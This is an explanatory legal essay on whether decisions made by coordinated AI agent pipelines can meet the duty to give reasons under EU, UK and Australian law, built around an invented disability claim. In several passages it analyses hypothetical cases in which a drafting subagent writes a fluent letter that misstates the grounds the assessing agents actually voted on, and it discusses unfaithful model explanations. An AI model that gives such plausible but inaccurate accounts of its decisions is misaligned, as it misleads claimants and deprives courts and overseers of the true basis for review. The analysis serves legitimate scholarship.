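# Can Decisions Made by Coordinated AI Agents Satisfy the Legal Duty to Give Reasons?

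## What is an agent pipeline, and why must public decisions come with reasons?

Public authorities decide who receives a disability benefit and who may stay in a country. In many such cases the authority has a legal duty to give reasons, meaning it must state why it decided as it did. The text that gives these reasons, usually a letter, is called the statement of reasons. Until recently, an official wrote that letter about a decision they or a colleague had made.

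AI systems can now do much of this work. *Governing with agentic AI* (OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government, 2026) reports that nearly all governments in the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, have adopted AI in some form. It also describes a shift from tools that answer questions to systems that pursue goals with more autonomy, often several AI models working together. Whether decisions from such a system can come with proper reasons depends a good deal on how the system divides the work.

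### How a pipeline works

An agent is an AI model that carries out a task in several steps, using tools or documents. The model is nearly always a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to produce new text in response to written instructions (the prompt). For example, an agent can search a database, read the results, search again and then write its answer.

An agent pipeline joins several agents, and any fixed steps between them, into one system. The orchestrator, which may be an agent or an ordinary program, divides the task, assigns the parts and combines the results. Each subagent does one part. A handoff occurs when an agent passes its output to another agent or to an official.

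*How we built our multi-agent research system* describes an agent pipeline built by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. A lead agent receives a user's question, plans the research and saves the plan to memory, because a long run can exceed the amount of text the model can hold. It then creates subagents and gives each a brief with an objective, an output format and some guidance on sources. The subagents search in parallel and return condensed findings. The lead agent combines these and either creates more subagents or stops. Finally, a separate agent goes through the report and the documents to find where citations belong. This order matters for giving reasons because a citation added after the report is written can show that a document supports a sentence, but not that the sentence came from the document.

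Subagents mostly work in isolation. According to *MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a subagent has its own context window (the text a model can take into account at one time), a specialised prompt and a short list of permitted tools, and it returns a concise summary. Mainstream products such as Claude Code and Codex already support this pattern. The design in *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) has a shared store for intermediate results, but only the orchestrator reads from it. In such systems, it is quite possible that no agent has read the whole file.

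A programmer does not necessarily choose the steps either. In the arrangement that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls "orchestrator-workers", the model itself divides up the task, case by case. This can go wrong. When early versions of Anthropic's lead agent gave short instructions about a semiconductor shortage, one subagent researched the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. Runs also differ even when the prompts are identical, so a public authority's system could break down the claims of two people with the same facts in different ways.

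Splitting the work among agents does not always improve the results, either. Ding and colleagues tested delegation on 166 workplace tasks and found that it made most of the open-source models more successful and more efficient, at extra cost. With delegation, the two closed commercial models cost more and did worse.

### How a pipeline differs from older systems

Most court rulings on automated public decisions concern technology simpler than agent pipelines, so the differences matter when applying those rulings to pipelines. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts the systems governments use into five types: hand-coded, glass-box, black-box, general-purpose and agentic.

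In hand-coded systems, such as the benefits platforms of Florida and Texas, people write fixed rules and the software applies them. A wrongly coded rule can do great harm, but in principle an expert can find the rule that produced a given refusal.

Scoring models derive their rules from past data. Experts can read the learned rules in a glass-box model. For example, the screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect, uses a standard statistical formula whose weights an auditor can inspect. In a black-box model, such as a deep neural network, even experts cannot understand the learned logic, and any explanation of a single result is an approximation.

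A chatbot is a general-purpose system that can explain its output in fluent prose, but Rystrøm and colleagues warn that the explanation may not reflect the basis of the output. Chatbots can also give wrong answers, as when New York City's MyCity chatbot told business owners that they could take a cut of their workers' tips. Still, a single chatbot exchange has one prompt and one answer, and a reviewer can read both.

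Agentic systems also act over time, so a reviewer who wants to explain a pipeline's result has to work through many prompts and answers, some written by one model for another. A pipeline can also contain every older type of system. For example, a rule program may check residence, a scoring model may flag fraud, and a language model may write the letter. A ruling about scoring models might therefore govern one step of a pipeline without settling how the law applies to the others.

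### An invented case: Ms Novak's mobility payment

Ms Novak does not exist, and neither does the benefit that she claims. The payment has two conditions, and a claimant must meet both: (A) she cannot walk 50 metres, and (B) this will last 12 months. The authority runs her claim through a pipeline, under an orchestrator that assigns the parts:

1. One subagent extracts the facts from her file.
2. One summarises the letters from her doctors.
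3. One searches the authority's policy for the passages that apply.
4. Three assess the claim, and each casts a vote.
5. One drafts the refusal letter.
6. An official signs it.

A refusal can rest on A, on B or on both. Ms Novak needs to know which, because evidence that rebuts one may be useless against the other.

Parts of this arrangement already exist. The closest counterpart is a system for unemployment claims described in *Learning When Not to Decide* by Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), who worked with Colorado's labour department. The first agent lists the legal requirements. A second checks each requirement against the stated facts and quotes the passage that satisfies it, and a third reviews the result and can overturn it. If a critical fact is missing, the system returns "inconclusive" and identifies the missing fact.

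Afane and colleagues tested the three-agent system on 250 constructed questions, more than half of which lacked a critical fact. Four commercial AI systems with the same legal materials identified the gap in only 15% of the incomplete cases on average, and mostly gave a decision in the rest. The three-agent system identified it in 89%, which fell to 75% when the three jobs were merged into one agent. The commercial models are now about a year old and the questions were cleaner than real files, so the exact numbers should not carry much weight. The more reliable lesson is that dividing the work can help with reasons, because it forces a separate finding on each legal requirement.

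The final steps resemble a Nevada plan discussed in *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?* (Pasquale, 2025). A tool would read hearing transcripts and evidence in unemployment cases and recommend a ruling, which a human referee would then sign or revise. The state hoped to cut the work from three hours to five minutes. Guidance on agentic AI from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency also describes planner, researcher and supervisor agents, and lists entitlements among the sensitive actions that a person may approve beforehand.

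### Administrative law and judicial review

Administrative law governs how public authorities use their powers. Those powers mostly come from legislation, and an authority must stay within them, follow a fair procedure and avoid arbitrary choices. The authority deciding Ms Novak's case may refuse her because she fails condition A or B, but not because its budget is tight, unless the legislation makes the budget relevant. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026), which draws on the American scholars Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule, places reason-giving and reviewability among the commitments found throughout this law.

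In judicial review, a court examines whether a public decision was lawful, not whether it was the best one. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Judicial review*, an official guide for England and Wales, describes it as a challenge to how an authority reached its decision. The court does not substitute its own view, and the authority may make the same decision again if it does so lawfully. Someone who only thinks the decision was wrong may do better with an appeal, where one exists. A judge reviewing Ms Novak's refusal would not normally decide how far she can walk. The judge would ask whether the authority applied the right conditions to her evidence fairly, which is hard to tell without the authority's reasons.

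### What reasons are for

Not every public decision must come with reasons. In *Yonggao Pan v Minister of National Security (Trinidad and Tobago)* (2024), a Chinese civil engineer challenged his deportation order, a standard form that set out the statutory provisions against him. He complained that it gave no factual account of what the minister had considered. The Judicial Committee of the Privy Council (JCPC), the London court that hears final appeals from Trinidad and Tobago, held that there is no universal duty to give reasons, but that fairness requires them in many circumstances, and that this form was sufficient. The case did not involve AI, so its remarks about reasons apply to agent pipelines only by inference.

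Those remarks are useful, though, because they identify what reasons are supposed to achieve. Reasons usually serve these purposes together, but when a machine writes them, they can serve some without serving the others.

One purpose of giving reasons is to let a person understand a decision and contest it. If the letter tells Ms Novak that her doctor reported that she can walk 80 metres, she can ask the doctor for a correction, but she can do very little if it says only that she does not meet the criteria. The barristers' chambers 11KBW, in a summary of the *Pan* judgment, notes that courts often judge what fairness requires by whether the person can make effective use of judicial review. For this purpose it hardly matters who or what wrote the letter. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), which discusses the United States, argues that language models can already generate such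 explanations if they have the case record, the criteria and the specific findings that led to the denial.

Reasons also give a court something to review. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) points out that, under American law, judges rarely know more than an agency does about medicine or engineering, but they can check whether it gave reasons and considered the whole record. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) adds that reasons partly make up for the public's inability to watch officials as they work. Both uses require the stated reasons to be the ones the decision was actually based on, rather than a plausible story composed afterwards.

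Reasons also "concentrate the mind and impose a discipline" on the decision-maker, in the words of the JCPC. In Ms Novak's pipeline, the drafting subagent writes the letter only after the vote, so writing it cannot discipline the vote. Requiring written findings on A and B before the vote would come closer to imposing that discipline, though it is still unknown whether writing disciplines a language model as it does a person.

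Finally, the state owes an explanation to a person it refuses, as a matter of respect. Pasquale takes this argument furthest. He accepts that a camera can justify a ticket for running a red light, and that a computer can handle fishing licences if applicants can appeal to a person. In weightier cases, he argues, a human should often have to give reasons that respond to the applicant's arguments, because a model only simulates an appreciation of who the applicant is. A claimant might answer that a prompt, specific letter from a machine shows more respect than stock phrases from an official after months of waiting. But that answer doesn't address the stronger half of Pasquale's case, which is that someone must take responsibility for the refusal.

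The choice between these purposes affects whether an authority can correct inadequate reasons after a claim is brought. If reasons exist mainly to assist the court, the authority could perhaps add to them during the litigation, but this would be too late if they exist out of respect for the claimant.

### How the result arose and what justifies it

The question "Why did the authority refuse Ms Novak?" can be answered in two ways. The authority can describe how the pipeline produced the result: a subagent summarised the medical letters, three others voted, and a majority of them chose refusal. It can also justify the result: the evidence shows that she can walk more than 50 metres, so she does not meet condition A. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) discusses the work of the legal scholar Jennifer Cobbe, who distinguishes, for English law, between explanations of how a decision was made and reasons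 why it was made.

The duty to give reasons mainly requires an authority to justify its decision. No authority has to describe the brain activity of its caseworkers, and there is a good argument that it need not describe a model's internal arithmetic either. Such a description could be accurate and still fail to connect the facts of the case to the law.

The separation is not complete, however. The actual grounds of a decision are the findings and considerations on which it rested at the time. After-the-fact reasons are composed once the decision exists, and they may differ from those grounds. Finding out which kind a letter contains requires examining how the decision was made. This means examining notes and testimony for a human decision-maker, but for a pipeline it means examining the log, which is the machine-made record of prompts, outputs and tool calls, and assessing faithfulness,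 the degree to which a model's explanation reports what determined its output.

*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026), using benefit eligibility as its example, argues that an ordinary language-model pipeline would at best add a summary of which parts of the file received attention, with no formal link to the statutory conditions. It proposes instead a probabilistic model with a separate node for each condition. The criticism applies to a pipeline that goes straight from file to verdict, but much less to the checklist system of Afane and colleagues, which organises its findings around the legal requirements. Even a well-organised checklist, however, does not show whether the decision was based on its entries.

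A refusal like Ms Novak's therefore faces three tests:

1. Are there adequate reasons?
2. Are they the actual grounds?
3. Is the decision attributable to someone with the power to make it?

Courts tend to address these questions under separate doctrines, and a decision can pass one test while failing another. Suppose two of the three assessing subagents voted to refuse a claim because they doubted condition B, and the drafting subagent then wrote a clear, well-evidenced letter about condition A. The letter might satisfy the first test but would fail the second. Or suppose the letter reports the assessors' findings exactly, but the legislation gives the power to refuse to a particular officer, who neither dealt with the claim nor authorised anyone else to. The reasons may then be adequate and true, even though nobody with the legal power to refuse the claim made the decision.

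## What must a lawful statement of reasons contain, and must it give the actual grounds?

Most of the law on reasons deals with whether an authority owes them and whether they are full enough. Courts less often ask whether a decision letter gives the reasons the authority acted on, because they usually accept an official's letter as accurate. That question tends to come up when an authority gives different reasons in court, and the rulings on such changes matter most for agent pipelines. None of the cases in this section involved AI, so applying them to a pipeline is an inference.

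### The European Union

Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) requires legal acts to "state the reasons on which they are based". Under Article 41(2)(c) of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, the right to good administration includes the duty to give reasons.

Article 41 binds the EU's own institutions and agencies, not a national benefits office. The Court of Justice held in *PI* (2019) that national authorities owe a comparable duty when they apply EU law. In that case, Austrian police had shut a massage parlour on the spot without a written explanation. When national authorities are not applying EU law, the duty comes from national law. Germany's administrative procedure code of 1976, for example, generally requires a written decision to state the essential facts and legal reasons behind it.

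The Court of Justice requires a "clear and unequivocal" statement of the institution's reasoning. It must contain enough for the person affected to see whether the decision may be flawed and to challenge it, and for judges to review it. How much detail is needed depends on the decision and its context. In *Elf Aquitaine* (2011), the European Commission had fined a French oil company for a cartel in which its subsidiary took part. The company argued at length that it had not controlled the subsidiary's conduct, and the Commission replied with little more than repeated assertions. The Court annulled the decision as far as it concerned the company. By that standard, if Ms Novak had argued that her doctor saw her on an unusually good day, a letter that merely repeated the doctor's figure would be vulnerable to challenge.

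The Court also separates the duty to give reasons from whether the reasons are right. If a statement is clear and complete but mistaken, the decision fails on its substance, not for lack of reasons. A fluent letter written by a language model could easily be such a statement.

### The United Kingdom

UK common law, which is judge-made, imposes no general duty to give reasons. The UK Supreme Court confirmed this in *Dover District Council v CPRE Kent* (2017), but added that fairness may require reasons even where no statute does. Many statutes require reasons, though unevenly. An English council must state its full reasons "clearly and precisely" when it refuses planning permission. From 2003 to 2013, it also had to summarise its reasons when it granted permission, but the government repealed that duty in response to suggestions that it was "burdensome and unnecessary". The legislation behind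 the benefit would normally determine whether a refusal like Ms Novak's needs reasons.

Judges have filled some of the gaps. In *Doody* (1993), the Home Secretary had not explained how he fixed the minimum terms of prisoners serving mandatory life sentences. Lord Mustill said that a prisoner who knew only the facts of the offence and the length of the term could hardly tell whether the decision had gone wrong. The House of Lords, then the highest UK court, required reasons because judicial review would otherwise be useless to the prisoner. An earlier ruling had required the Civil Service Appeal Board to give reasons. Oxford University Press' *Reasons* explains that the Board performed a judicial function and that its decisions could not be appealed. But a dental institute failed in 1993 to obtain reasons for its low research rating, largely because the rating was a matter of academic judgment.

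Planning cases have since added other circumstances in which the common law requires reasons. In *Oakley* (2017), councillors had approved a football stadium on protected Green Belt land against their officers' advice. The Court of Appeal required them to explain why, partly because nobody could infer their reasons from a report they had rejected. The Supreme Court endorsed this in *Dover*, where a committee had approved 521 homes in a protected landscape although its officers recommended 365. Lord Carnwath said the common law should fill gaps in the statutory rules only where the case for doing so is particularly strong, as when a council overrides its advisers, departs from important policies and faces substantial public opposition.

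By analogy, a pipeline's reasons would be obscure if its assessing subagents rejected an earlier subagent's conclusion. But Ms Novak's refusal would not affect the public as widely as a housing estate would, so *Doody* would be the better precedent for her. Without reasons, she could not tell whether the authority had applied the right conditions.

One long-standing argument against a wider duty is the burden it imposes. In *Oakley*, Lord Justice Sales agreed with the result but worried that such duties might deter volunteers from serving as councillors and slow down the planning system. Sales (2025), a lecture he gave after becoming a Supreme Court judge, examines how well judicial review suits decisions made with AI. The burden argument is much weaker for a pipeline, which can write a full letter in seconds, but that ease also makes a full letter a less reliable sign that anyone thought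 carefully about the claim.

Where an authority does owe reasons, judges usually measure them by Lord Brown's summary in *South Bucks v Porter (No 2)* (2004):

- The reasons must be intelligible and adequate, so that the reader can understand why the authority decided as it did.
- They must give its conclusions on the "principal important controversial issues" and show how it resolved any issue of law or fact.
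- They can be brief and need not mention every consideration.
- They must not leave a substantial doubt about whether the authority made a legal error, such as misunderstanding a policy.
- A challenger must show that the inadequate reasons caused them substantial prejudice.

Lord Brown's passage was about planning, but judges apply it across public law, as the Upper Tribunal noted in *R (on the application of Ellis) v Secretary of State* (2020), an immigration case. Suppose Ms Novak's doctor wrote that she could walk 80 metres and her physiotherapist wrote 30. The distance would then be a principal issue, and the authority would have to explain in its letter why it preferred the doctor's figure. It would not have to discuss every appointment in her file.

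*Dover* also shows how a body with several members can fail this test. The council tried to find the committee's reasons in the minutes, which recorded the views of three members who supported the scheme. Lord Carnwath replied that this assumed, without proof, that the majority shared those views, when the law required the reasoning of the whole committee. Even if the majority did share them, the views left serious gaps, because the members had not explained why they believed landscaping could hide the development when their officers thought it would be "largely ineffective". An authority that used one assessing subagent's explanation as the reasons for a majority vote would probably face the same objection.

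A committee that follows its officers' report is in a better position, because a court will normally infer that it adopted the report's reasoning. An authority could argue the same for an official who signs a pipeline's draft, but the inference is reasonable only if the official had a real opportunity to disagree.

### Australia

The High Court of Australia held in *Public Service Board of NSW v Osmond* (1986) that there is no general common law duty to give reasons for administrative decisions. Mr Osmond, a public servant, had appealed over a promotion, and the Board dismissed his appeal without explanation. Scholars have criticised the ruling, but legislation has reduced its effect.

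Section 13 of the Administrative Decisions (Judicial Review) Act 1977 (ADJR Act) lets a person who could challenge a federal decision under the Act request a written statement. The statement must set out the findings on material questions of fact, refer to the evidence behind them and give the reasons for the decision. The decision-maker normally has 28 days to supply it. The Act excludes some kinds of decisions, for which a person may have to request reasons under other legislation. When another federal Act requires written reasons, section 25D of the Acts Interpretation Act 1901 requires the decision-maker to also set out findings on material questions of fact and refer to the evidence, whatever word the other Act uses for reasons.

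These provisions suit a pipeline that works through a checklist. For Ms Novak, the finding might be that she can walk 80 metres, the evidence would be the doctor's letter, and the reasoning would be that 80 metres is more than the limit in condition A.

The leading case on what a statement of reasons must contain is *Wingfoot Australia Partners Pty Ltd v Kocak* (2013). A worker with a neck injury claimed compensation, and a magistrates' court referred three medical questions to a panel of doctors, which answered them with written reasons. Victoria's Court of Appeal found the reasons inadequate. It held the panel to the standard of other decision-makers with similar functions. According to the High Court of Australia's summary of the appeal, that standard required findings, some identification of the evidence and an intelligible explanation of how the evidence led to the findings.

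The High Court disagreed. According to the Australian Government Solicitor's *Express law No. 200* (2013), the court held that the duty is "no more and no less" than the statute imposes, so general remarks about the purposes of reasons are of limited use. Because the panel's job was to form its own opinion, it did not have to explain why it rejected the opinions of the parties' experts. But it did have to set out the "actual path of reasoning" that had led it to its opinion, in enough detail for a court to see whether it had made an error of law (judgment quoted in Mondaq's *Everything happens for a reason*).

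*Wingfoot* reduced how much the panel had to write but still required a true account. The High Court was interpreting one Victorian statute, and another might require something different. Still, the Australian Government Solicitor considers many of the Court's general comments applicable to federal decision-makers. The High Court took a similar view earlier in *Yusuf* (2001), holding that when a tribunal must set out its findings, a court may infer that the tribunal did not consider an unmentioned matter material. That inference only makes sense if the statement is supposed to reflect what the tribunal actually thought.

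### Reasons that come after the decision

An authority challenged over a poorly reasoned decision letter will often want to add to its reasons. English courts allow this only within limits, set out in *R v Westminster City Council, ex parte Ermakov* (1995). Mr Ermakov had moved from Greece and applied to the council for housing as a homeless person. The council sent enquiries to Greece to check his story, received no reply and refused him. When he challenged the refusal, the council submitted an affidavit giving a different reason, that he had accommodation available in Greece. The Court of Appeal would not let the council defend its decision with reasons wholly different from those in the letter, and held that he was entitled to have the decision quashed.

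The council's lawyers in *Ermakov* presented the affidavit as the truth, and it may well have been. The council still lost, because an authority cannot defend a decision on its actual grounds if it gave the applicant different ones. A court may admit evidence that clarifies the original reasons or corrects a slip of expression, but not evidence that fundamentally changes them. The earlier example, in which the vote was about condition B and the letter was about condition A, is very similar. If the authority defended the refusal by citing the assessors' doubts about B, it would be relying on reasons it had never given Ms Novak.

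In *Nash v Chelsea College* (2001), Stanley Burnton J considered whether the later reasons were consistent with those first given, whether they were clearly the original reasons of the whole committee, the risk that someone had composed them afterwards to support the decision, the length of the delay and the circumstances in which they emerged. A court may still refuse later reasons that it believes to be genuine. CASCAIDr's *Northamptonshire County Council, ex parte W [1998] ELR 291 (QBD)* (2017) describes a case in which the judge admitted such evidence but would not have done so automatically. Solicitors Journal's *Loud and clear* reports a dispute over the licence for a sexual entertainment venue, in which the judge thought it "plainly appropriate" to let a council rely on its committee's amplified reasons.

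The Court of Appeal applied the same caution to official records in *Lanner* (2013). According to New Law Journal's *Administrative law* (2013), the court ruled that an authority may not produce evidence that directly contradicts its own records of what it decided and how, unless the circumstances are exceptional. UK Human Rights Blog's *When a decision-maker gives retro-reasons* (2013) explains that courts hearing judicial reviews rarely take oral evidence, so they generally accept the authority's account of the facts and, in return, hold it to its formal records.

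If courts come to treat a pipeline's log as such a record, an authority could have two conflicting official accounts, one in the log and one in the letter. Human decision-making seldom produces a comparable log, because nobody records what a caseworker was thinking.

The EU Court of Justice repeated in *Elf Aquitaine* that a person must in principle receive the reasons at the same time as the decision, and that learning them during the court proceedings does not cure their absence. Judges do accept some clarification of reasons an institution has already given, particularly in disputes with EU staff.

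Australian law differs because an official who answers a section 13 request nearly always writes after the decision. The statement must still give the reasons for which the official made the decision. A human official can consult their memory, however unreliable, but a subagent that finished its run a month ago has no memory of it beyond what the system saved. Prompting the same model again would produce a new explanation, not a recollection. An authority that used a pipeline would therefore have to build its statement from findings that the pipeline recorded at the time.

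### What happens when reasons are missing or inadequate

In England the usual remedy is to quash the decision, as in *Ermakov*, but judges have some choice. In 2003 the Court of Appeal ordered a council that had not published its reasons for a planning permission to do so. The council in *Dover* asked for similar leniency, but Lord Carnwath refused because the missing reasons were central to the justification for the permission. He also noted that the council had not tried to write them out in the three years since it issued the permission, which perhaps showed how hard it was to reconstruct a committee's reasons from its minutes.

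Authorities can also get round *Ermakov* by deciding again, as in *Ellis*. Mr Ellis, a Jamaican father of two British children, applied for permanent residence, which the Home Office's policy was normally to grant after six years. It offered him three more years instead, without explaining why it was departing from the norm. After he obtained permission for a judicial review, the same caseworker sent a second letter that cited his criminal record.

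The Upper Tribunal distinguished four situations in which an authority can use later reasons:

1. The new reasons explain the old ones.
2. They amount to a fresh decision.
3. They deal with material that was not available the first time.
4. The authority admits that its first decision was flawed and makes a new one to the same effect.

The second letter could not explain the first, because the first had given no reason, but it was valid as a fresh decision. The original refusal was unlawful, but Mr Ellis still lost because section 31(2A) of the Senior Courts Act 1981 requires a court to refuse a remedy if the outcome would very probably have been much the same. The only exception is for reasons of exceptional public interest. The objectors in *Lanner* also failed to get the permission quashed, partly because the council had by then made the decision again with proper reasons.

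An authority using a pipeline could easily rerun Ms Novak's claim overnight to get a better letter, or rerun it several times and keep the refusal that reads best. *Ellis* should be of little help to an authority that did this. The tribunal was confident about the outcome because the same caseworker had reached it twice, whereas two runs of a pipeline can differ even when nothing about the case has changed. A court might reasonably ask how many times the authority ran the claim and what the other results were.

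In the EU, inadequate reasons breach an essential procedural requirement. The courts can raise the point themselves and annul the decision, although they sometimes decline to annul when the institution had no discretion and would have to make the same decision again. Delsignore and Ramajoli (2021), in *The 'Weakening' of the Duty to Give Reasons in Italy*, ask whether the duty is losing force in Italy alone or across Europe. They defend the duty partly because reasons let people accept the administration's point of view, a benefit that a court cannot restore by finding that the outcome would have been the same.

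In Australia, the remedy for inadequate reasons depends on the statute. Under section 13 of the ADJR Act, a court can order a better statement, but that order leaves the decision in place. In *Palme* (2003), the High Court held that a minister's failure to give adequate reasons for cancelling a visa did not invalidate the cancellation. By contrast, CommBar Matters' *Written reasons for the opinion of a Medical Panel* explains that if a Victorian medical panel's reasons fall below the *Wingfoot* standard, that is itself an error of law, for which a court can quash the panel's opinion. The High Court did not quash the opinion in *Wingfoot*, because the reasons were adequate and the opinion had no continuing legal effect.

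### Is a sound justification enough?

Some legal scholars conclude from these rules that a well-reasoned letter should satisfy the law whether or not a machine helped to write it. *Thoughts on the Black Box* (Slosser, 2022) restates an argument from an earlier, longer work with co-authors. It argues that courts don't ask what happened in an official's brain, so the law requires only the legal basis of the decision, in a form the person can use to reapply or appeal. Slosser adds that human explanations are often poor, and that a refused applicant may receive little more than standard text with the rules and a remark that the information did not fit the criteria. Slosser therefore concludes that AI systems should meet the human standard, "no more, no less".

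Slosser also proposes checking this with a test modelled on Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence. A human official and an AI system each draft a decision on the same case. A senior official, who does not know which draft is which, chooses the more convincing one and bases the final decision on it.

Several legal rules support this side. Under *Porter*, reasons can be short and need cover only the main issues. In *Dover*, Lord Carnwath declined to let the content of the duty vary with the procedure behind a decision, although he was comparing councils with planning inspectors, not people with machines. The Court of Justice checks whether a statement is clear without requiring it to be correct. None of these authorities requires an agency to disclose a model's internal calculations. AUSPUBLAW's *Struggling to Combat the Code* (2025) lists as an open question whether source code and training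 data could even satisfy a duty to give reasons. Under the tests above, they would not be enough by themselves, since neither would show Ms Novak which condition she had failed.

But the comparison with brains is only a reply to a demand for technical detail. The officer's evidence in *Ermakov* concerned which of two ordinary reasons, both easy to put in a letter, had led to the refusal. A court can likewise ask, without looking inside any model, whether the assessing subagents refused Ms Novak's claim because of A or because of B.

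That is the main strength of the view that an authority must give the reasons it relied on. Cobbe, in *Administrative law and the machines of government* (2019), applies the English case law on reasons, including *Nash*, to machine-learning systems. Cobbe also cites cases in which a court may infer from an authority's silence that it had no good reason, as it could with a human decision-maker. The wording of the law often supports the same view. Article 296 refers to the reasons on which acts "are based", and *Wingfoot* to the path by which the panel "in fact arrived". Danish law, from which Slosser and colleagues started, requires an explanation to be truthful as well as sufficient.

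A defender of the first view can reply that human officials often rationalise too. An official may refuse a claim on instinct and then look for a respectable ground, and courts rarely find out. This makes rationalisation hard to detect, but it does not show that the law accepts it, and the council in *Ermakov* lost when the discrepancy came to light.

The same letter is weaker evidence of how the authority reasoned when a pipeline writes it than when an official does, even if the legal standard is identical. An official who has to write the letter usually made the decision or worked with someone who did, and a badly reasoned decision often produces a visibly bad letter. The drafting subagent can write an excellent letter about a vote in which it had no part. In a lecture summarised in Leiden University's *Gateways for Humanity* (2023), Fink observed that lawmakers and courts shaped the duty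 around human decision-makers and designed it to protect people against known human flaws. Benefits officials did not commonly write fluent accounts of other people's decisions, so the duty was probably not designed to guard against that.

Slosser's test has the same weakness, because the more convincing draft wins. If the senior official studies the evidence and adopts that draft's reasoning, the reasoning becomes the actual ground of the decision and the objection no longer applies. If the official merely prefers the better prose, the winning draft may be only plausible, which is what the other side fears. Slosser acknowledges other limits. The proposal covers only a fairly small set of routine decisions, such as applications for certain benefits. People may also distrust a machine's explanation even if it matches an official's word for word, and adopting today's human standard could entrench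 a low one.

Some scholars doubt that the existing duty is sufficient. Fink and Finck's *Reasoned A(I)dministration*, which examines EU bodies' use of AI to inform their decisions, finds the duty a useful starting point that leaves several matters unclear. When it was written, neither data protection law, which has its own rules on explanations, nor the draft AI Act filled the gaps. Galetta and Hofmann's *Evolving AI-based automation* (2023) is more optimistic. It argues that established EU principles can cope, but only if authorities give detailed reasons, especially about the information and data they used. For Ms Novak's pipeline, that would mean naming the passages the assessing subagents relied on, not just the doctor's letter that the drafting subagent cited afterwards. Ferrari Zumbini's *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process* (2026) compares national reports and takes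 a similar middle position, concluding that automation changes the duty but does not cancel it.

A different objection applies even when the letter is honest. In *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State*, Sarid and Ben-Zvi worry about predictions that nobody can independently verify when they receive them. They borrow the example of an algorithm that predicts someone's taste in shoes from the fruit they buy for breakfast. Such a prediction may be accurate, but nobody can explain why, and a decision that relies on it fails to respect the person as someone who can understand and respond to reasons. They also fear that if the state relied widely on such predictions, people would understand less and less of the public life they live under.

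They are not worried about an opaque model if people can check its predictions, as they can check a face-recognition match by looking at the photograph. They are also not worried about models that can show which data and calculations led to a result. And they accept that greater accuracy or efficiency can sometimes outweigh their concerns.

Their distinction separates the two conditions in Ms Novak's case. Anyone can check a finding about condition A against her medical letters. Condition B requires a forecast of whether her difficulty will last 12 months. If a subagent cites her surgeon's expected recovery time, an official can check that too. But if a statistical model puts the chance of recovery at 70% based on thousands of other patients, the letter can report that figure truthfully and still give her nothing to respond to. The letter would state the actual ground but might be inadequate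 under *Porter*, because she could not understand why the authority had decided as it did.

On balance, Slosser better describes what the law requires reasons to contain, and the second side better describes where they must come from. An authority must justify its decision in ordinary legal and factual terms, and it must give the justification it acted on. This is clearest in *Wingfoot* and in the English cases on later reasons. It is less settled in the EU, where courts mostly check that reasons are clear and timely. They deal with hidden motives partly through a separate rule against misuse of powers, which applies when an authority uses a power for a purpose other than its stated one.

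A duty to give the actual grounds can be hard to enforce. A claimant who receives a coherent letter will often have no way to show that it misreports the decision, and an authority that loses the case can decide again. A plausible but inaccurate statement of reasons may therefore stand in practice even where the law forbids it. A pipeline's log could help a claimant expose the mismatch, if she can obtain it, but it would not show whether a subagent's written reasons reflect what determined its vote. That is a question for experiments on faithfulness.

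### The three systems compared

| | European Union | United Kingdom | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| **When must an authority give reasons?** | Generally, for EU legal acts and decisions (Article 296 TFEU, Article 41 of the Charter). National authorities owe a comparable duty when they apply EU law. | When a statute requires it, or when fairness does (*Doody*, *Oakley*, *Dover*). There is no general common law duty. | When a statute requires it, often on request (section 13 of the ADJR Act). There is no general common law duty (*Osmond*). |
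| **What must they contain?** | A clear and unequivocal account of the reasoning, sufficient for challenge and review. | An intelligible and adequate explanation of the conclusions on the main disputed issues (*Porter*). | Under sections 13 and 25D, findings of fact, the evidence for them and the reasons. Otherwise it depends on the statute (*Wingfoot*). |
| **Must they be the actual grounds?** | The wording of Article 296 implies it, but courts mainly examine clarity and timing. | In substance, yes. A court will not normally let an authority replace its stated reasons with different ones, even true ones (*Ermakov*). | Yes under the statute in *Wingfoot*, which required the actual path of reasoning. *Yusuf* supports a similar reading of duties to set out findings. |
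| **Can the authority add to them later?** | In principle not for the first time in court, though it may clarify reasons already given. | It may clarify them, but not fundamentally change them. It may also make a fresh decision (*Ellis*). | A statement on request normally follows the decision, but must give the reasons held when the official made it. A court can order a fuller one. |

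## Who has made the decision when many agents contributed to it?

Attribution is the question of who, in law, made a decision. Legislation usually gives a power to the holder of a named office, such as a minister or a tax commissioner. *New Machinery of Government* describes automated tools that may assist or even displace officials in exercising the powers Parliament grants them by statute.

An authority cannot give the actual grounds of a decision until it is clear who made it. Huggins, in *Addressing Disconnection*, quotes the legal scholar Will Bateman's point that reasons must come from the person who exercised the power, "rather than a lawyer or public relations expert". If nobody with the power to refuse Ms Novak's claim has refused it, the drafting subagent's letter gives reasons for a decision that has not been made.

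### The tax office's letter to Mr Pintarich

The best-known ruling on this point is the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). It concerned a letter template, a far simpler system than a pipeline of AI agents.

In November 2014, Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to waive all the interest. The Commissioner of Taxation had delegated the power to waive interest to a Deputy Commissioner. Mr Celantano, an officer in Hobart, had authority to use that power in the Deputy Commissioner's name.

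Mr Celantano spoke to Mr Pintarich and agreed to let him pay a lump sum, but the two men had different understandings of what it would cover. According to Mr Celantano's note, Mr Pintarich would pay the tax itself while the office considered the interest. Mr Celantano then keyed some details into one of the office's hundreds of letter templates. The system produced a letter and sent it from another location, and he never read it. In the letter, the office agreed to accept $839,115.43, "inclusive of an estimated general interest charge". Relying on the letter, Mr Pintarich borrowed the money from his bank and paid on time.

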